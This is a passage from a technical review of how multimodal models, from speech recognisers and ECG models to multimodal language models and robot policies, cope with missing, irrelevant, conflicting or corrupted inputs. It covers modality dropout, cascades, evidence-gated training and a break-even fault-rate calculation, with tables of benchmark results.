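
The LSTM trained with video was about five points worse on sound alone than the one trained without video. Dropout closed two thirds of that gap, but the model still failed the test at this noise level. It passed at the three quieter levels.

The conformer that concatenates its inputs passed at every noise level when trained with dropout. Without video, it even made fewer errors than the audio-only baseline, so training with video seems to have improved its use of sound.

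But using a conformer does not by itself make a model robust to missing video. After ordinary training, the version with cross-attention got nearly every word wrong without video. Dropout cut its error rate to 45.43%, still 13.6 points worse than the audio-only baseline. The error rate with dropout was even higher when only some frames were missing at random, at 55.38% with a quarter missing and 79.58% with three quarters missing. The model had been trained only on complete or empty videos, not on videos with gaps.

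A conformer trained with 90% of its video frames missing did worse on complete video than on video with every eighth frame missing, with error rates of 27.58% and 26.51% respectively. This is probably because its training included almost no complete videos.

It also matters which inputs are dropped. For the recogniser trained with dropout in the earlier three-score comparison, sound was removed from a quarter of the training examples and video from another quarter. Its error rate was 23.64% with video and 33.55% without. Dropping only the video, in half of the examples, raised the error rate with video to 24.33% but lowered the rate without it to 31.67%. If the microphone is reliable and the camera is not, it makes sense to drop only the video during training.

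The test compares each model only with its own baseline and with itself, so a recogniser that passes is not necessarily the best choice. The ordinary conformer with concatenation fails, but at the loudest noise level it has a lower error rate with video than the cascade, which passes. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### A separate path for missing video

Dropout leaves it to the network to work out how to behave with and without video. A cascade builds the distinction into the design. For each moment $i$, with sound $a_i$ and video frame $v_i$, it computes

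$$\text{output}_i = \begin{cases} A(a_i) & \text{if the frame is missing} \\ V(A(a_i),\, v_i) & \text{if the frame is present} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is an audio network and $V$ is an audio-visual network on top of it. A shared decoder turns the outputs into text. Chang and colleagues describe a way to train this system so that it keeps its audio-only performance:

1. Train the audio network and the decoder on sound alone.
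2. Freeze all of their weights.
3. Add the audio-visual network and train only that part, using sound and video.

When the whole video is missing, the system performs the same calculation as it did before the third step, so its errors can't increase. When some or all of the video is present, the audio-visual network could in principle make the output worse, but it did not in the experiments with the concatenating conformer.

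The frozen version had an error rate of 33.54% without video, the same as the baseline, and 30.06% with complete video. Ordinary training reached 24.96% with video, so freezing the audio path lost about 60% of the possible improvement from video. The audio network had learned only what was useful for processing sound alone, and the audio-visual network could not change it.

Training both networks together, with the video missing in three quarters of the examples, worked better (the cascade in the table). The cascade loses the formal guarantee, but it was the only method that passed with every architecture and noise level. Its extra layers do not explain its success, because an ordinary conformer with the same total number of layers had an error rate of 34.88% without video, above the baseline.

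Unlike a model trained with dropout, a cascade requires information about which frames are missing. Switching to a separate audio-only model would also work when the whole video disappears, but it takes more memory and computation and cannot make good use of a video with gaps. It is also harder to use for live transcription, because the two models would not share the decoder's record of what the speaker has said so far.

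### What does dropout cost when every input is present?

Three studies from 2026 give very different answers. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit, for a language model that interprets recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs). The model receives each ECG both as a series of measurements and as an image. In half of the training examples, the researchers removed one of the two, chosen at random.

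| | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy, both inputs | 81.99 | 80.29 |
| Diagnostic accuracy, image missing | 36.77 | 77.91 |

Dropout raised accuracy without the image by 41 points and lowered accuracy with both inputs by 1.7 points. The paper gives no margin of error for the 1.7-point drop.

The benefit was so large because the original model failed to work well without the image, which should have been easy. The researchers had used software to draw each image from the measurements, so it contained no information about the heart that the measurements lacked, and an ideal model would lose nothing without it. The encoders were frozen throughout training, so they can't have deteriorated. The 45-point drop must have come from the layers after them, which had learned to depend on the image.

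Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the model can do in any situation it trains for. If a situation makes up a share $q$ of the training examples, its average loss can be at most $1/q$ times the overall average, because losses are never negative. The image is missing in a quarter of the examples, so the average loss in that situation is at most four times the overall average. A low overall loss therefore limits the loss when the image is missing, but the limit is loose and does not cover situations that never occur in training.

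In *AffectVerse*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the dropout rate in a model that recognises emotions from video, sound and text. Without dropout, the missing-modality gap was 5.12%. A rate of 0.15 reduced the gap by 63% and lowered the score with all inputs by 0.57%. A rate of 0.30 reduced the gap to 0.66% but lowered the score with all inputs by 1.95%.

The smaller gap makes the higher rate look better than it is. If all these figures are percentage points on the same tests, the score with an input missing rose by about 2.7 points at a rate of 0.15 and 2.5 points at 0.30. Doubling the rate therefore did not improve that score, and the gap shrank further only because the score with all inputs fell.

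In *PULSE* (Liang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), dropout did not measurably reduce performance. The task was to recognise which of eight everyday activities a person was doing, such as packing a suitcase or clearing a table, from motion capture (which tracks the body with cameras and markers), wearable motion sensors, eye tracking and muscle signals from the forearm. The table shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the best score among three standard networks trained on that input alone.

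| Inputs available | Ordinary training | With dropout | Single-modality baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 46.0 | 48.0 | – |
| All except motion capture | 28.2 | 33.8 | – |
| All except wearable sensors | 36.4 | 43.8 | – |
| Only motion capture | 34.7 | 39.4 | 44.9 |
| Only wearable sensors | 27.1 | 31.8 | 33.2 |
| Only muscle signals | 11.5 | 15.3 | 20.2 |

With only one input left, the model trained with dropout still scores below the single-modality baselines, but by much less than with ordinary training. For motion capture, the shortfall drops from 10.2 points to 5.5. The comparison is rough because the baselines include other architectures and were trained only once per data split. Stronger baselines are also possible, since another network scored 37.8 using only the right-wrist accelerometer.

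The study is also small, with 235 test recordings from 33 volunteers. Dropout's improvement was statistically significant only when motion capture was missing and when muscle signals were the only input. With all four inputs, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 6.5. That range includes a loss as large as the one in ECG-R1, so the true effects in the studies may differ less than the headline figures do.

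### Where the cost comes from

A small example shows why practice with missing inputs can make a model worse with complete ones. Sensors A and B measure a quantity that has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.5. A simple model multiplies both readings by the same weight $w$ and adds them, and a missing reading counts as zero. Its expected squared error is

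$$(1-2w)^2 + w^2 \quad \text{with both sensors, and} \quad (1-w)^2 + 0.5\,w^2 \quad \text{with one}$$

The best weight depends on how often a sensor is missing in training.

| Training examples with one sensor missing | Best weight | Error with both sensors | Error with one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Half | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Separate weights for each case | 0.40 or 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

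When one sensor is missing, the other should get more weight. A model with only one weight must use it in both cases, so dropout lowers the error when a sensor is missing but raises it when both work. If every training example lacks a sensor, the model does worse with two working sensors than with one, much like the recogniser that did worse on complete video.

The last row has no such drawback because the model can change its weight when a sensor is missing. A neural network can learn to do this if it has enough capacity and can recognise the placeholder. This may explain why, with the same data and noise, dropout raised the LSTM's error rate with video by 2.5 points but slightly lowered that of the conformer with concatenation.

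How much removing inputs during training hurts the model also depends on the inputs. In ECG-R1, both inputs show the same heartbeat, so the correct diagnosis hardly depends on which one is available, and training for either case requires little compromise. The sound and video of a person speaking contain different clues to emotion, so a model that often trains without one of them gets less practice at combining them.

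Dropout may even improve the score on complete inputs when data are scarce. It turns each recording into several training examples, which makes it harder for a model to memorise coincidences between inputs. That would fit the higher average in the activity study, although the increase may be due to chance.

### Why dropout does not prepare a model for wrong inputs

Dropout training can teach a network to ignore the placeholder that replaces a removed input, because the placeholder looks the same every time. A blurred picture or another patient's blood test has no such constant appearance. The remaining inputs during dropout training are as reliable as the original data, so this training doesn't teach the model to rely on them less.

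In the two-sensor example, suppose that sensor B keeps reporting but its error variance rises from 0.5 to 5. The model trained without dropout has an error of 0.92. The model trained with dropout in half of the examples has an error of 1.18, because it gives each reading more weight. A model with separate weights also has an error of 0.92, because B is not missing and the model still uses the weights for two healthy sensors. Using sensor A alone would give an error of 0.33.

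Real networks are more flexible, but the driving results are consistent with this limit. Hao and colleagues' map-drawing models, trained with both dropout and altered data, improved mainly when cameras or frames were missing. However, CMT held up best in MultiCorrupt's tests of corrupted sensors, though not necessarily because of dropout.

Dropout can still help with a corrupted input if another part of the system detects the fault and replaces the input with the placeholder. A silent microphone or a black camera image is easy to detect, but a caption that belongs to another picture is much harder, and dropout offers no protection if the system misses it.

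### Training on damaged inputs

The more direct approach is to corrupt inputs during training, but this can protect against one fault while increasing the harm from another. In the sensor example, suppose that B is noisy in half of the training examples and A is always healthy. If the model can weight each sensor separately, the best weights are 0.59 for A and 0.11 for B.

| Training | Both healthy | B noisy | A noisy |
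|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B noisy in half of examples | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.86 |
| Minimise the worst single fault | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Training with a noisy B cuts the error from noise in B by about two thirds, but doubles the error if A fails instead. The trade-off was milder in the driving detector MVX-Net, where training on simulated faults helped with damaged cameras but not with damaged lidar.

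Kim and Ghosh's answer, which follows from their linear model of shared information, is to train against whichever single fault currently does the most harm. If $L_i$ is the model's loss when only source $i$ is corrupted, they minimise

$$\max_i L_i$$

Each training step works as follows:

1. Make one copy of the training examples for each source, and add noise to only that source.
2. Calculate the model's loss on each copy.
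3. Adjust the model to reduce the largest of these losses.

For example, if the loss is 0.9 with noisy lidar and 0.4 with a noisy camera, that step trains only on the lidar fault. Training switches to the camera fault once the model improves enough that the camera fault gives the higher loss. This requires a separate calculation for every source. Kim and Ghosh also propose a version that needs less computation and corrupts one source per step, in turn, but it reduces the average loss over the faults instead of the worst loss.

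They tested both versions on a detector that finds cars using a camera and lidar. Both made the detector more robust to noise in a single source while preserving its performance on clean data. In the sensor example, aiming for the same robustness nearly doubles the error with healthy sensors, from 0.20 to 0.38, which is worse than using A alone. A fixed pair of weights applies the same protection against noise to every input, whereas a deep network can learn to recognise noisy features and adjust only when they appear.

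That ability depends on which faults the network has trained on. Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on altered data often fails to carry over to kinds of damage absent from the training set, and their own frame-dropping experiment is an example. They trained a cascade with random frames missing, including on videos that had lost 90% of their frames. At the loudest noise level, its error rate was still 34.17% when the whole video was missing, slightly above the audio-only baseline. An engineer who wants protection from fog, a loose cable and a dirty lens therefore has to simulate all three, and then test the model on faults left out of the simulation.

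## Do large multimodal language models and robot policies have the same weakness?

The designer of a driving detector knows which sensors it will have and can simulate their faults during training. Developers of large multimodal language models have less control because users choose the inputs and can attach a silent recording or an unrelated document to any question. Many of these models do worse when given such irrelevant inputs, though some hardly change. Robot policies built on similar models can also fail because of a camera they do not need.

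A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. To handle other inputs, developers add encoders that turn pictures or recordings into lists of the same kind. The model can then process a picture, a recording and a written question as one sequence. Attention lets it combine information from any part of that sequence as it writes its answer.

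The sequence has no fixed slots, so a user can include three images or none without retraining the model. A missing input needs no placeholder, whereas the BLIP-2 classifier described earlier had learned to depend on an image. But every extra input adds tokens that can draw attention away from the useful ones, and nothing marks which tokens are irrelevant or faulty.

### Inputs that should make no difference

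Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, added five seconds of irrelevant audio to questions that can be answered from the text alone. They tested six open models from 2025: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, two of Voxtral, Phi-4-Multimodal and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The table shows results for two of them, in per cent. "Changed" is the share of answers that switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

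| Added audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, maths: correct | Changed | Phi-4, science: correct | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | – | 78.8 | – |
| Silence | 79.2 | 10.2 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
| Noise | 78.6 | 9.6 | 74.4 | 16.6 |
| Everyday sounds | 77.9 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 16.2 |

Adding silent audio left Qwen's accuracy in maths unchanged, but only because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The study did not test whether a harmless change to the text, such as an extra sentence, would also change some answers.

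Telling the models to focus on useful information barely helped. Taking a majority vote over eight answers raised accuracy and made the answers more stable, but noise still lowered Phi-4's science score from 83.7% to 77.4%, a larger drop than without voting.

Irrelevant text can also interfere with how models answer questions about images. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated passages from Wikipedia, which generally lowered accuracy and made models answer "no" more often. The effect was stronger when the prompt introduced the passage as a possible caption.

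Even accurate text can make a model perform worse. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested newer models on about 500 pictures of unusual scenes, with and without a correct description.

| Model | Correct, image only (%) | Correct, with true description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 60.1 |
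| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 29.3 |

Three of the six models did worse when given a true description, which would never reduce an ideal predictor's expected performance. One Qwen3 model improved and the other got worse, so one model's result is a poor guide even to closely related models.

### Adding an input or moving a fact?

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses simple logic puzzles to control which modality each fact appears in. For example, a model is told that Bob is curious and that curious people are purple, and has to conclude that Bob is purple. The rules are always in text, but a fact can be a sentence, a spoken recording or a small diagram. The models tested were Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal, which are all open and have 5.6 to 8 billion parameters.

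In one test, a single fact decides the answer and the other facts are distractors. With everything in text, the models were right 94.45% of the time on average. With the facts spread over text, image and audio, accuracy fell to 70.29%. This drop combines two effects, because spreading the facts adds other kinds of input and also often moves the decisive fact out of text, the format these models handle best. The paper's detailed results make it possible to separate them:

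| Decisive fact | Distractors | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 96.4 |
| Text | Text | 94.5 |
| Text | Image and audio | 80.2 |
| Text, image or audio, at random | The other two | 70.3 |

About 14 points of the 24-point drop come from presenting the distractors as an image and a recording while the decisive fact stays in text. The other 10 come from moving the decisive fact out of text. The first row is from a separate test, so it is only roughly comparable, but it suggests that the same distractors do little harm as text.

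Models vary widely around the 14-point average. When the decisive fact was in text, moving the distractors into image and audio lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 96.3% to 70.7%, but MiniCPM-o's only from 91.2% to 91.0%. Putting all inputs into one sequence therefore does not inevitably cause the weakness.

Extra modalities helped in some of the other puzzles. These are average accuracies in per cent:

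| What the inputs contain | Text only | Image only | Audio only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same decisive fact in each | 96.4 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.7 |
| A different fact in each, any one of which is enough | 97.0 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 98.7 |
| One of three necessary facts in each | 94.6 | 73.2 | 82.4 | 52.0 |

(The paper prints 91.0 for images in the top row, but the four models' scores average 81.0.)

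Giving a model the same fact as text, a diagram and a recording improves accuracy over the diagram or recording alone, but lowers it compared with the text alone. The combination beats text alone only when each input contains a different fact that is enough to answer the question, and then by 1.7 points. That gain may not come from the extra modalities, because the combined version contains three sufficient facts and the text-only version contains one, so three sentences of text might have worked just as well.

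The largest loss occurs when the model has to combine a fact from each input. The models could identify the individual facts almost perfectly, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is recognising and reasoning in one step. In the puzzles with distractors, models were substantially more accurate when asked to list all the facts before answering, which a user can request without changing the model.

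The researchers also tried material from an existing benchmark that presents the same mathematical expression, graph or board position as text and as an image. Average accuracy was 66.2% with text, 58.7% with images and 63.6% with both, so adding the image to the text again lowered accuracy slightly.

### Inputs that contradict each other

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models on inputs that are clear but wrong. They wrote 255 questions about 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a ticking clock, which people recognise about equally well from video, sound or a written description. They then replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about something else. Each question has four answers and an option to decline.

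The models were Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6, Phi-4, VideoLLaMA2, Uni-MoE-2 and VITA-1.5. GPT-4o-mini received a written description of the sound instead of the recording. These are average accuracies when the models answered directly, on the half of the benchmark that uses AI-generated video and sound:

| Inputs swapped | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
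| Sound | 89.3 |
| Video | 83.9 |
| Text | 70.5 |
| Video and sound | 79.6 |
| Sound and text | 68.7 |
| Video and text | 36.4 |

Swapping the text lowers the score by 19.5 points, even though the video and sound still match. The models rely heavily on text, so a wrong document does more damage than a wrong recording. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the written passages contain more detail than the clips.

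They also calculate that sound makes a negative contribution in seven of the ten models, mainly because models score lower when only the sound is right (36.4%) than when all three inputs are wrong (52.6%). But when all three are wrong, the correct response is nearly always to decline, so the two scores measure different skills, and comparing them does not show that the sound misled the models.

The next table shows how often people and models declined to answer, in per cent.

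| Inputs swapped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Average of ten models | 4.1 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

With all three inputs swapped, the models still answered about half of the time. They were also overconfident. In these cases, Gemini 2.5 gave its chosen option an average probability of 96.9% but was right only 60% of the time. Reasoning step by step made Gemini 2.0 more accurate on matching inputs, but it declined to answer less often when all three inputs were swapped (50.8% of the time, down from 81.4%).

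Human performance is a less convincing standard when two of the three inputs are swapped. The three inputs then usually conflict, yet the annotators almost always chose an answer, presumably because the swapped material rarely matched any of the options. Outside a multiple-choice test, three conflicting inputs would be a good reason to decline to answer. When the researchers removed the options for both Qwen3-Omni models, accuracy with two swapped inputs fell from about 66% to 6%.

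The effect also depended on the model and the question in other tests. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), a false caption lowered accuracy on questions about the picture by 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.6% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. On questions about the sound, it lowered models' accuracy by up to 22.7%. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested whether models could detect misleading claims about a video's images. Removing the sound improved accuracy by five to six points for Qwen2.5-Omni, Video-SALMONN-2 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, but MiniCPM-o 2.6 did better with both inputs.

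### Damaged inputs

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on inputs that were damaged but still recognisable. It used 273 multiple-choice questions, each with sound and either video or an image, and 14 kinds of damage. The 14 models were six versions of Gemini (from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, Qwen3-Omni-30B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, OmniVinci-9B, OLA-7B and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, at the heaviest level of damage.

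| Model | No damage | Words dropped | Noisy image | Sound partly muted | No image | No sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 69.7 | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 70.0 |

The Gemini models start from higher scores than the other models but lose about as much when inputs are damaged. A noisy image lowers their scores by 11.6 points on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. Blurred or low-resolution images do little harm. People also find damaged inputs harder, but on the same questions the models lose 5.5 points more than people do with damaged sound, and 9 to 11 points more with damaged text, images or both.

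Twelve of the 14 models did worse with partly muted sound than with no sound, by up to 5.3 points, which fits the earlier finding that silence can interfere. But nine models did better with the noisy image than with no image. According to a separate summary in the paper, damaged images did more harm than missing ones in all 14 models, but this does not match the paper's main results. Based on the main results, it makes sense to leave out a mostly silent recording, but not necessarily a grainy picture.

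Kang and colleagues also damaged two or three inputs at once, in 29 combinations, for four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and MiniCPM-o 4.5. In 113 of the 116 results, the model scored at least as high as its worst result with one damaged input. The three exceptions were all for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which scored at most 1.1 points lower.

A second fault may still do harm. Many combinations use milder damage than the worst single fault, and the comparisons do not always cover the same questions. Annotators had removed images and recordings too damaged to interpret, which may have left easier questions in some conditions. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.6% with words dropped but 77.8% when the image was also noisy, and the extra noise is unlikely to have helped.

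All 14 models did worse when the text was mildly damaged and the image was very noisy than when both were heavily damaged. They may rely more on text that looks nearly intact, even if an important word is missing. The researchers offer a similar explanation but note that the scores alone cannot confirm it.

None of these studies covers models released in late 2026, which may do better.

### A robot that depends on cameras it does not need

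A vision-language-action policy is a multimodal model that produces movements instead of text. It learns by imitating demonstrations, which are much scarcer than the text and images on the web. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) studied one such policy, π0.5, on a simulated robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist. When the robot drives across a room, the head camera shows where to go, while the wrist cameras mostly show the floor.

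The researchers covered 30% to 70% of the images from both wrist cameras with black rectangles and left the head camera clear. The average squared difference between the policy's movements and the demonstrated ones rose by 31.4%, and its success rate fell from 42.3% to 15.5%. The researchers suggest that the policy had learned to associate a familiar view of the floor with being on the right path.

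The study labels a camera useless if it rarely shows the object that matters for the task. For navigation, the selection required only one of the wrist cameras to be useless, so the other may sometimes have shown something helpful. But a differently trained policy still succeeded 37.3% of the time with the same images covered, so the robot mostly didn't need them.

Random dropout did not solve the problem. A policy trained with it also succeeded only 15.5% of the time with the wrist images covered. Dropout treats all cameras alike, so it does not teach a policy which one matters at a given moment.

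The researchers' alternative, evidence-gated regularisation, tells the policy during training which cameras show the relevant objects:

1. For each camera, measure how much of the image the object to be handled occupies. If it is visible, add 0.3 times the area of its destination, such as a bin.
2. Divide each score by the highest score of any camera, which gives an evidence value $E$ from 0 to 1.
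3. If $E$ is below 0.2, corrupt that camera's image and penalise any change in the policy's action.
4. If $E$ is above 0.5, corrupt every other camera and again penalise any change.

Suppose a drinks can fills 4% of the head camera's view and a bin fills 10%. The head camera's score is $0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.07$. If the can fills 1% of the right wrist camera's view and the left wrist camera sees neither object, the evidence values are 1 for the head camera, 0.143 for the right wrist and 0 for the left. The policy then learns to act on the head camera alone and to ignore changes in both wrist cameras, but the penalty for the right one is only 29% as strong as for the left, because $(0.2-0.143)/0.2 \approx 0.29$.

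The total training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{ignore}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rely}}$$

where $L_{\text{ignore}}$ and $L_{\text{rely}}$ are the penalties from steps 3 and 4. The method needs object outlines during training but adds no computation when the robot is running. The table shows success rates in per cent for 11 navigation tasks and 36 manipulation tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

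| Task and condition | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Evidence-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, all cameras clear | 42.3 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| Navigation, wrist cameras covered | 15.5 | 15.5 | 37.3 |
| Manipulation, all cameras clear | 12.5 | 7.5 | 16.4 |
| Manipulation, useless camera covered | 9.4 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| Manipulation, only one useful camera clear | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

The new method removes most of the loss in navigation when the cameras are covered, and barely reduces performance when they are clear. With covered cameras, the policies differed on only four of the 11 navigation tasks. The new method did better on all four, which gives $p = 0.0625$, just above the usual threshold for significance. The improvements in manipulation with covered cameras were statistically significant.

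The new method also covers parts of images during training, so some of its advantage may come from exposure to similar damage. Neither comparison policy was trained this way, so it is unclear from the results how much the evidence values contribute. Yang and colleagues also did not train a policy on the head camera alone, so it is unclear whether adding wrist cameras made the ordinary policy worse.

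The benefit carried over to real robots. On a two-armed robot with three cameras, an unfamiliar object in view reduced the ordinary policy's success rate from 70% to 30%, while the evidence-gated policy succeeded 85% of the time with the object present and 80% without it. On another robot with one camera and two touch sensors, evidence for touch came from contact or a match with a known surface pattern. With only the useful touch sensor intact, gating raised successes from 8 to 18 out of 20 attempts. With an unfamiliar object in the camera's view, the increase was only from 11 to 14, which could easily be chance.

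## How can the gain be weighed against the added exposure?

A robot's dependence on its wrist cameras matters more the more often something blocks them. If they are blocked once in a thousand runs, a policy that does slightly better with clear cameras may be the right choice even if it nearly always fails with blocked ones. That policy is clearly the wrong choice if the cameras are blocked every other run. A short calculation gives the blockage rate at which the better choice changes.

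### The break-even fault rate

In terms of the three scores from the start, let $G = M - S$ be the gain over the single-modality baseline when the new input is clean, and $L = S - M'$ the loss against it when the new input is faulty. If the new input is faulty in a share $p$ of cases, its average benefit is

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

which falls to zero at the break-even fault rate

$$p^* = \frac{G}{G+L}$$

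When the fault is a missing input, $G + L$ is the missing-modality gap, so the break-even rate is the predictive gain $G$ divided by that gap. If $G$ is positive and $L$ is zero or negative, there is no break-even rate, and on this measure the input is worth having no matter how often it fails.

Two speech recognisers from 2019, now mainly of historical interest, illustrate the calculation. Chang and colleagues list error rates for a recogniser by Makino and colleagues of 20.5% with sound and video, 24.0% with the video missing, and 21.5% for an audio-only model. This gives $G = 21.5 - 20.5 = 1.0$ and $L = 24.0 - 21.5 = 2.5$, so the break-even rate is $p^* = 1.0/3.5$, or 28.6%. For the recogniser that showed catastrophic fusion, the corresponding error rates are 26.2%, 71.8% and 35.8%. Its gain is 9.6 points and its loss 36.0, so it breaks even at 21.1%. Video helps this recogniser almost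 ten times as much, yet it tolerates a lower fault rate, because the break-even rate depends only on the ratio of loss to gain.

Chang and colleagues' own cascade has no break-even rate, because even without video it makes fewer errors than the audio-only model.

The table uses Sui and colleagues' cross-attention model on SNLI-VE as a current example. The text-only baseline on that dataset scores 81.85. The table also includes their two remedies (editing one layer and retraining with some images missing) and a combination of both.

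| Model | With image | Image missing | Gain | Loss | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.64 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 | 23.6% |
| One layer edited | 86.53 | 74.41 | 4.68 | 7.44 | 38.6% |
| Retrained | 85.70 | 79.92 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 66.6% |
| Retrained, then edited | 86.51 | 80.09 | 4.66 | 1.76 | 72.6% |

Retraining nearly triples the break-even rate, but the retrained model has a higher average benefit than the original only when more than about 6.5% of images are missing. At 5%, the original's average benefit is 3.8 points and the retrained model's is 3.6. The break-even rate shows only whether a model beats the baseline, so choosing between two multimodal models requires comparing their average benefits at the expected fault rate. Combining retraining with the edit beats the original once about 1% of images are missing, but on the two other architectures that Sui and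 colleagues tried, adding the edit to retraining brought no further recovery.

These percentages are approximate because F1, unlike accuracy, is not an average over individual cases. On the multiple-choice test about pictures, which is scored by accuracy, the scores of 50.79, 47.17 and 38.94 give a break-even rate of 30.5%. The rate is 33.1% when images are wrong rather than missing.

The break-even rate is unreliable when the gain is small. On Hateful Memes, the cross-attention model gains 0.41 points from images and loses 10.78 without them, which gives a break-even rate of 3.7%. But the scores vary by 0.4 to 0.5 points between training runs, so the true gain and the break-even rate could both be zero.

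### When the old input can fail too

The formula leaves out faults in the baseline's own input. To count the benefit of redundancy, an engineer has to compare the two models in four situations: both inputs fine, only the new one faulty, only the old one faulty, and both faulty. Hao and colleagues' tests of the map-drawing model MapTR cover all four, with cameras as the old input and lidar as the new one. The faults are missing cameras and lidar interference.

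| Situation | Cameras alone | Cameras and lidar | Benefit of lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fine | 50.3 | 62.5 | +12.2 |
| Lidar faulty | 50.3 | 41.5 | −8.8 |
| Cameras faulty | 15.0 | 39.1 | +24.1 |
| Both faulty | 15.0 | 22.7 | +7.7 |

Adding lidar helps the model far more when the camera fails than it hurts when the lidar fails. If each sensor independently fails in 10% of cases, both work in 81% of cases, only the camera fails in 9%, only the lidar fails in 9%, and both fail in 1%. The average benefit of adding lidar is then 11.3 points. The simple formula, which ignores camera faults, gives 10.1.

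For MapTR, the lidar is worth having either way. The rescue value matters more when the simple formula gives a negative answer, as it does for the 2019 recogniser with $G = 1$ and $L = 2.5$ if its video is faulty 40% of the time. The average benefit is then $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.40$. Now suppose the sound is also faulty in 10% of cases, that good video then saves 10 points, and that video makes no difference when both are faulty. (These last figures are invented.)

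| Situation | Benefit of video | Share, independent faults | Share, linked faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fine | +1.0 | 54% | 59% |
| Only video faulty | −2.5 | 36% | 31% |
| Only sound faulty | +10.0 | 6% | 1% |
| Both faulty | 0 | 4% | 9% |
| **Average benefit** | | **+0.24** | **−0.09** |

With independent faults, rescue adds 0.60 points, which is enough to make the camera worth having. In the last column, 90% of the sound faults coincide with a video fault, perhaps because a poor connection damages both. Each input still fails as often as before, but rescue adds only 0.10 points, which is too little to make the camera worth having.

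Linked faults do not always lower the average benefit. If MapTR's sensors each fail 10% of the time and fail together 8% of the time, the two situations with faulty cameras contribute 1.1 points instead of 2.2. The average benefit still rises slightly, to 11.7, because both sensors are healthy more often and two damaged sensors still perform better than damaged cameras alone.

### Switching back to the simpler model

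A system can avoid much of the loss if it checks the new input and uses the single-modality model whenever the check raises an alarm. Suppose the check detects a share $d$ of faults and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of clean inputs. After an alarm, the system is the baseline, so the benefit is zero. On average it is

$$(1-p)(1-f)\,G - p\,(1-d)\,L$$

For the 2019 recogniser with 40% faulty video, a check that detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good video raises the average benefit from −0.40 to $0.57 - 0.10 = +0.47$. It also raises the break-even fault rate from 28.6% to 79.2%. A perfect check would raise the average benefit to +0.60.

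| Share of video faulty | No check | With the check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 40% | −0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

When only 1% of the video is faulty, the check does slightly more harm than good, because rejecting good video loses more than rejecting faulty video saves. A check is worthwhile only if $p\,d\,L$ exceeds $(1-p)\,f\,G$, which in this example requires a fault rate above 2.2%.

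The formula assumes that the faults the check misses are as harmful as the ones it catches. A loudness meter catches silence but misses a soundtrack from another clip, which may do more damage. If missed faults cause a loss of 5 points instead of 2.5, the benefit at 40% drops from 0.47 to 0.37. The old input also needs its own check. If the system falls back on bad sound, it loses the help that the video could have provided.

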